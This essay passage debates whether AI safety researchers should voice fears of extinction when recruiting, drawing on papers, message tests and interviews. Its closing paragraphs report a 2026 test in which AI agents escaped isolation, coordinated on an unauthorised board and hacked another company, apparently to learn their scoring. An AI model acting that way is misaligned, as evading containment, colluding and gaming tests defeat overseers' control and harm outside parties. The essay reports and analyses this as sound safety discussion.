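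People also disagree about which work should count as AI safety. *Beware safety washing* warned about companies that say "safety" when they mean other qualities the public might like, such as a lack of bias or hatred. A commenter replied that a company trying to make future AI harmless should start by making it harmless now. The commenter added that anyone can check a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so it is hard to say objectively that a company is doing it wrong. The study by Ren and colleagues gives the commenter some support, because it found that the main bias benchmarks did not closely track capability, while those for scalable oversight did. But this shows only that larger models won't automatically be less biased, not whether reducing bias would help prevent a catastrophe.

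## Should researchers who fear catastrophe say so when recruiting?

Researchers who fear catastrophe could keep a growing field from losing that original concern by mentioning it to everyone they recruit. The engineering framing makes this awkward, because it appeals partly by sparing newcomers talk of extinction. Researchers who fear catastrophe disagree about whether keeping quiet works and whether it is honest.

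### Emphasis, omission and denial

Suppose a researcher who fears extinction invites a student to work on a classifier that misreads stop signs. She could say that she worries mainly about people losing control of AI, but emphasize stop signs for the rest of the conversation. She could omit that worry and talk only about road safety, which is a true reason for the work but not her main one. Or, if the student asks whether the project has anything to do with fears of extinction, she could deny it.

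The best-known cases are emphasis or omission.

| Case | What the audience was offered | Where the larger fear appeared | Closest description |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2015 open letter | A call for "robust and beneficial" AI | Late in the attached research document | Omission in the letter, emphasis in the document |
| Bostrom's 2015 talk at the Royal Society | The ethical design of AI | In the best-seller that had made him famous | Omission |
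| "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) | Five kinds of accident | In a citation of Bostrom, and in Amodei's interviews | Emphasis, at least for Amodei |
| "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) | Four problems for engineers | In a newsletter for people already worried about AI | Omission |

In 2016, Amodei may have stated his main reason for working on safety. In the interview that Conn introduced, he said his interest in safety began with systems that were accurate but failed unpredictably. He also said he was "glad there's someone thinking about" the extreme scenarios. Hendrycks's 2021 paper, however, omitted the reason that mattered most to him.

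None of these people is known to have told an audience that they did not fear catastrophe. Tegmark came closest in 2015, when he told the press that the danger of the Terminator scenario was that it distracted from the real issues. Taken literally, his remark dismissed only the film's malevolent robots, and Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on malevolence. But someone who knew only the film could easily have concluded that Tegmark saw no danger of machines wiping people out. Much of the dispute over reticence is about whether speakers are to blame when a true statement leaves the same false belief as a denial would.

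### Reasons for holding back

Recruiters who keep quiet about their fear of catastrophe often worry about first impressions. Hobbhahn's listeners took him less seriously when he opened with extinction, and someone who has already dismissed the speaker may not listen to the technical part.

Seth Baum, the risk analyst who interviewed Amodei in 2016, treats the problem as one of social psychology. In *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, Baum (2017) distinguishes extrinsic measures, which impose rules or incentives on researchers, from intrinsic measures, which get researchers to want beneficial AI for themselves. He thinks intrinsic measures matter at least as much, because people's reactions to a rule can decide whether it works. Dog owners generally clean up after their dogs even though officials rarely enforce the law, but a constitutional ban on burning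 the American flag might lead people to burn more flags in protest.

By this reasoning, a warning about extinction could backfire if researchers think it will lead to outsiders restricting their work. The critics who called the 2015 research agenda "anti-AI" seem to have read it that way.

Baum suggests building social norms in favour of beneficial AI, choosing messengers whom researchers respect, framing the message to appeal to them, and stigmatising AI that isn't beneficial. Amodei and Olah relied on respected messengers and an appealing frame. They avoided stigma, which seems the most likely of the four to provoke a defiant reaction. Baum found little earlier research on promoting beneficial AI and borrowed examples from areas such as environmental protection, so his account is a plausible theory about AI researchers rather than a finding about them. Following his advice also doesn't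 require researchers to hide their fears of catastrophe. Hinton and Bengio are among the most respected messengers in the field, and both have warned openly about extinction since 2023.

Saying little about catastrophe also lets people who disagree about its likelihood work together. A car maker and someone who fears superintelligence can both want a system that detects unfamiliar data. Baum told Amodei in 2016 that the paper was a "clever solution" because it could appeal to two groups that disagreed about superintelligence but, in his experience, both cared about the effects of their work. He quoted Stuart Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about building "bridges that don't fall down" because they just call it building bridges. AI researchers who thought the same way would need no special motive to work on safety.

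Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, proposed to end the quarrel between "presentists" and "futurists" by grouping people into different factions. One would be the "intellectualists", who develop AI for intellectual reasons. Someone worried about biased classifiers and someone worried about extinction could then be on the same side, against people who gave little thought to either problem.

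But shared work gets harder when the two reasons call for different projects. The student with the stop signs will sensibly go on improving the classifier if she thinks the aim is road safety. If she knows that her supervisor is worried about losing control of AI, she may notice that another dataset of road signs does little about that and suggest a more relevant project. Hendrycks and Woodside relied on people who feared extinction to check that the field's work remained relevant, and recruits can't help with that unless someone tells them the work is meant to reduce that risk.

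Another reason for caution is that alarming language can discredit the subject for everyone. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) writes that a few years earlier some of the least sensible people had become the most prominent, and that a backlash was inevitable because they used language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. Amodei runs Anthropic, which would have to stop much of its work if the most extreme demands succeeded, so he has an interest in calling them unreasonable. But in the same passage he says the world is much closer to real danger than it was in 2023. He is asking people to describe the danger soberly, not to leave it out.

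The best quantitative evidence for leaving catastrophe out comes from a test on the American public. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes. They showed 1,063 people 15 sets of four messages each and asked which message in each set was the most compelling and which was the least. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst.

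Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. The group takes existential risk seriously but recommends campaigning on jobs and children to create public demand for rules that would also reduce the larger risk. Such a campaign would omit the group's main reason for wanting these rules, although the plan itself is published for anyone to read.

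Their method ranks messages against one another, so it can't show whether the messages about extinction persuaded anybody. They also wanted to know what would make people sign a petition or contact a politician, whereas a recruiter needs a few people to change careers. Existential risk did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of the six themes. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that people already in AI safety "were all moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger". They call these people unusual in this respect, but a message that most people dislike can still be a good way to find others like them.

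### Is leaving it out a form of lying?

In October 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who ran the AI company Conjecture, attacked reticence as dishonest in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They had heard many people in AI safety reason that it would be good to stop progress towards AGI but that nobody can, and that asking for it would make them look extreme and lose influence over things that can be changed. These people concluded that they should ask for something feasible and be tactical about the rest, without telling outright lies. Leahy and Alfour replied that hiding a belief "in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things, is lying", whatever the intention.

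They were thinking mainly of policy, and their chief example was the responsible scaling policy, in which a company promises to have certain safeguards in place before it develops more dangerous systems. They accused people of praising these policies in public while privately believing that a saner world would already have stopped. As a result, they said, others kept telling them that most of the AI safety community disagreed with them.

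Suppose that 40 of 100 researchers fear catastrophe, but 35 of them will say so only if they see at least 10 others saying it. The remaining five speak regardless. Everyone sees five worried people, so the other 35 stay silent, and each of them concludes that hardly anyone agrees. Each person's silence is prudent given everyone else's, but together they hide a large minority. If another five decide to speak anyway, the total reaches 10 and the remaining 30 join in. The Center for AI Safety tried to get past this threshold with its 2023 statement on extinction, by having many people speak at once.

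Many readers objected to the word "lying". One commenter said people usually call this misleading or, at most, a lie by omission. The commenter also argued that campaigning for a second choice isn't dishonest, so someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it might pass, as long as they don't pretend to prefer $15. Ryan Greenblatt, who was friendly with many of the people accused, argued that Leahy and Alfour had also misjudged what those people believed. He said many of them thought well-designed safety rules could bring the risk below 10 per cent without stopping everything, so they were not concealing a wish to stop. But he agreed that AI companies and others should state their views clearly, and that avoiding true statements to gain power was "sketchy".

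Leahy and Alfour singled out Paul Christiano, accusing him of "the loudest silence". Christiano replied that he had never hidden his views. He often said that building AI later and more slowly would reduce the risk of catastrophe, and usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult. Eric Neyman, who worked with Christiano, pointed to a truck that had been circling Parliament Square in London, showing a video of Christiano giving a 10 to 20 per cent chance of an AI takeover. The director of the campaign group behind the truck also worked at Conjecture, so people linked to Christiano's accusers were relying on his frankness about the danger. Any silence on his part was about whether to stop AI.

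Neyman also thought that accusing people of bad faith makes discussion almost impossible, because nobody can then take their words at face value. Reticence can undermine trust in the same way. A machine learning researcher who read Hendrycks's 2021 paper and later found his newsletter item would learn that he had deliberately left out his main concern. The researcher might admire the tact or start wondering what else safety researchers weren't mentioning. Nobody appears to have measured which reaction is more common.

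In a follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*, one of the pair repeats an objection he found especially bad. The objector argued that leaving something out can't by itself be a lie, because witnesses in court swear to tell "the whole truth" as well as nothing but the truth. The oath does show that people don't ordinarily owe each other the whole truth, but it also shows that they sometimes do, when someone else is relying on what they say to make a serious decision.

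Researchers who fear catastrophe have a stronger duty to say so when recruiting than when writing a paper. A reader can check a paper's experiments on misread stop signs without knowing why the author cares, so the author owes the reader accurate results and an honest answer to any question about motives. A student deciding whether to spend five years in a research group relies on the group's account of why the work matters. If its leaders think the main purpose is to prevent extinction and don't say so, they withhold something that could change the student's decision. Recruiters can still start with the technical problem, as Hobbhahn did, provided they explain the larger fear before the student commits.

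Reticence also depends on predicting how people will react. *You Aren't in Charge of the Overton Window* argues that public debate is a complex system that nobody can predict reliably enough to manipulate. (The Overton window is the range of opinions people can voice without seeming extreme.) That is a fair warning to anyone who expects talk of stop signs in one decade to lead to concern about extinction in the next. People who speak bluntly also make predictions, but even if they are wrong, they have told their audience what they think.

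### Does speaking plainly work?

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks reticence is also a poor tactic. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) describes a dinner with an elected official where he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. Their boldest suggestion was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and that this could start within three years.

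Soares defines courage as naming what one thinks is the real problem, which a speaker can do politely and while inviting disagreement. He considers it cowardly for someone who thinks the danger is large to argue that even a tiny chance of disaster deserves attention. By this standard, the 2015 research agenda's comparison with home insurance was frank if its authors thought the chance of catastrophe was small, but cowardly if they thought it was large. Arguing from a tiny chance can also fail because listeners distrust it, as Hobbhahn noticed.

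Soares argues that policy suffers most from reticence. SB 1047 was a California bill that would roughly have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature passed it, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Soares had advised its drafters to say much more explicitly that AI could cause extinction. One drafter concluded from the veto that the bill had already been slightly too controversial. Soares thought politicians had taken it for ordinary regulation of a new industry, because people who expected AI to kill everyone would not ask for annual reports.

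Soares concedes that the veto fits both explanations. One commenter thought a stricter bill would have been easier to attack and less likely to pass. Soares answered that he remembered expecting this too, but thought his version would have done more for public debate. His general point, which doesn't depend on what happened to the bill, is that legislators choose rules to suit the problem they have in mind. If they have heard only about unreliable products, they have no reason to write rules for a machine that resists being switched off.

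Soares's main evidence that bluntness works is the advance praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals, and five gave strong praise. People they had only a slight connection to, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the geneticist George Church, also responded well. But Soares reports that most people who worked in AI, whom the engineering framing was meant to reach, declined to comment. The commenter who disagreed about the bill also thought that politicians had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved, regardless of who had been talking to them.

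In March 2026 Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about the book, then answered counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin and questions from the audience. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Kestin and Soares asked people beforehand and afterwards how likely AI was to cause extinction or something similarly bad if companies went largely unimpeded. Of the 15 people who had known a little about the subject, nine gave a higher probability afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, two gave a lower probability and none gave a higher one.

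Ten people are too few to show that experts resist such talks. The audience had also chosen to attend an event about extinction, and its median estimate was already between 40 and 60 per cent beforehand, compared with 5 per cent among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. The results are therefore weak evidence about sceptical researchers. The American message test may have had such a different result because a single sentence about extinction is less persuasive than one about jobs, while an hour gives a speaker time to explain the argument and answer objections.

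Specialists in AI safety disagree about this too. Six of the 17 people McLean interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) named poor communication as one of the movement's mistakes. Four thought some people pushed views that were too extreme or strange. They complained that Yudkowsky was too confident of disaster and that PauseAI, a protest group, might put people off. Evan Hubinger criticised Conjecture for opposing responsible scaling policies because the policies didn't go far enough. David Krueger thought the movement was instead too scared to say that AI might take over, even though saying so gets attention and makes the concern clear.

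Other complaints were about how people made the case. Nine of the 17 thought the movement relied too much on long, abstract arguments like Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's. Eight thought it was too insular, and two of these blamed jargon such as "p(doom)" and "x-risk", which can make the movement sound like a cult. Researchers could fix all of this and still talk about extinction by using plain words and starting from evidence.

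McLean counted only the people who raised a subject, so the 11 who didn't mention communication may have had no complaint about it or may have been thinking of something else. Nobody from Soares's institute was available for an interview. McLean also chose people who took existential risk at least somewhat seriously, which excluded anyone the movement's messages had driven away.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

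Some people want less talk of extinction because they think it draws attention from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It also quotes a *Washington Post* article on how students at Stanford and similar universities had become "fixated on the AI apocalypse". Critics in the article complained that the claims sounded more like religion than research. If the editorial is right, talk of extinction does harm even when it succeeds in recruiting students.

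Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep them consistent. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were, and how much each would matter.

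The headlines about extinction made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently make people less concerned about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read them also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harm. In the second, they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the distraction theory predicts, but this drop narrowly missed statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The drop did not recur in the third and largest experiment, in which every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

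These results are evidence against the idea that hearing about one danger makes people forget another. But the participants were members of the public who answered questions right after reading a few headlines. Researchers have limited time and foundations have limited budgets, so work on one danger can still displace work on another. Someone can remain just as worried about discrimination and still choose a doctorate on deceptive AI over one on fairness. Testing for this kind of distraction would require tracking where researchers and money go.

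Safety researchers can also needlessly treat the two causes as rivals. Two of McLean's interviewees thought people in AI safety had been too quick to dismiss colleagues who studied discrimination and the concentration of power. Adam Gleave noted that both groups want more testing and independent audits. He added that stopping a language model from saying toxic things is good practice for getting it to do what people intend. A recruiter can honestly make these points as long as they also say which problem worries them more.

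### What changed between 2023 and 2026

The Future of Life Institute's 2015 letter asked for research without mentioning superintelligence, so researchers could sign it without taking a position on the subject. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out, the institute published a letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. That letter asked whether people should risk losing control of civilisation, and more than 30,000 people signed it. Signing the institute's October 2025 statement did require taking a position on superintelligence, because it called for a prohibition on developing it until there was broad scientific agreement that this could be done safely and strong public support for doing it.

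Speaking openly about catastrophe made the subject respectable but did not keep the public interested, even as the institute became more frank. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, March 2026) observed that after the warnings of 2023, people started using AI for work, school and children's parties and stopped discussing the end of the world.

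Six months later, the US government adopted the word that Amodei and Hendrycks had avoided. On 29 September 2026, an executive order told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" when they meant AI, according to *What's In A Name? Executive Order Directs Agencies To Say 'Super Intelligence'...* by the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026). The order left the legal definition of AI unchanged, so the new term covers spam filters as well as machines that could outwit any human. Researchers no longer risk sounding like cranks when they use the word, but they can't rely on it to convey the original fear. To help a recruit understand that fear, they now have to describe a system more capable than people that pursues a goal people didn't intend and can't stop it from pursuing.

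AI systems have also begun to fail in ways that make the description easier to follow. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

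During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents got past the barriers around them, co-operated without permission and entered another company's computers. An engineer in 2016 would have recognised part of this as reward hacking, like the boat that circled in a lagoon collecting points, though the boat could not leave its game. Amodei argued in 2016 that researchers should stick to failures they could observe in existing systems. At the time, that rule excluded machines that escape human control, but by 2026 it included them.

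After the break-in, a recruiter can now offer an engineer a concrete problem, such as how to keep 1,200 agents from communicating. The engineer is likely to ask what would happen if the agents were more capable and pursued something more than a score. Still, the break-in doesn't prove that AI will cause a catastrophe. The agents were trying to get information about a test, and a sceptic can blame the people who built the barriers, as California did when it sued OpenAI over the attack (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026).
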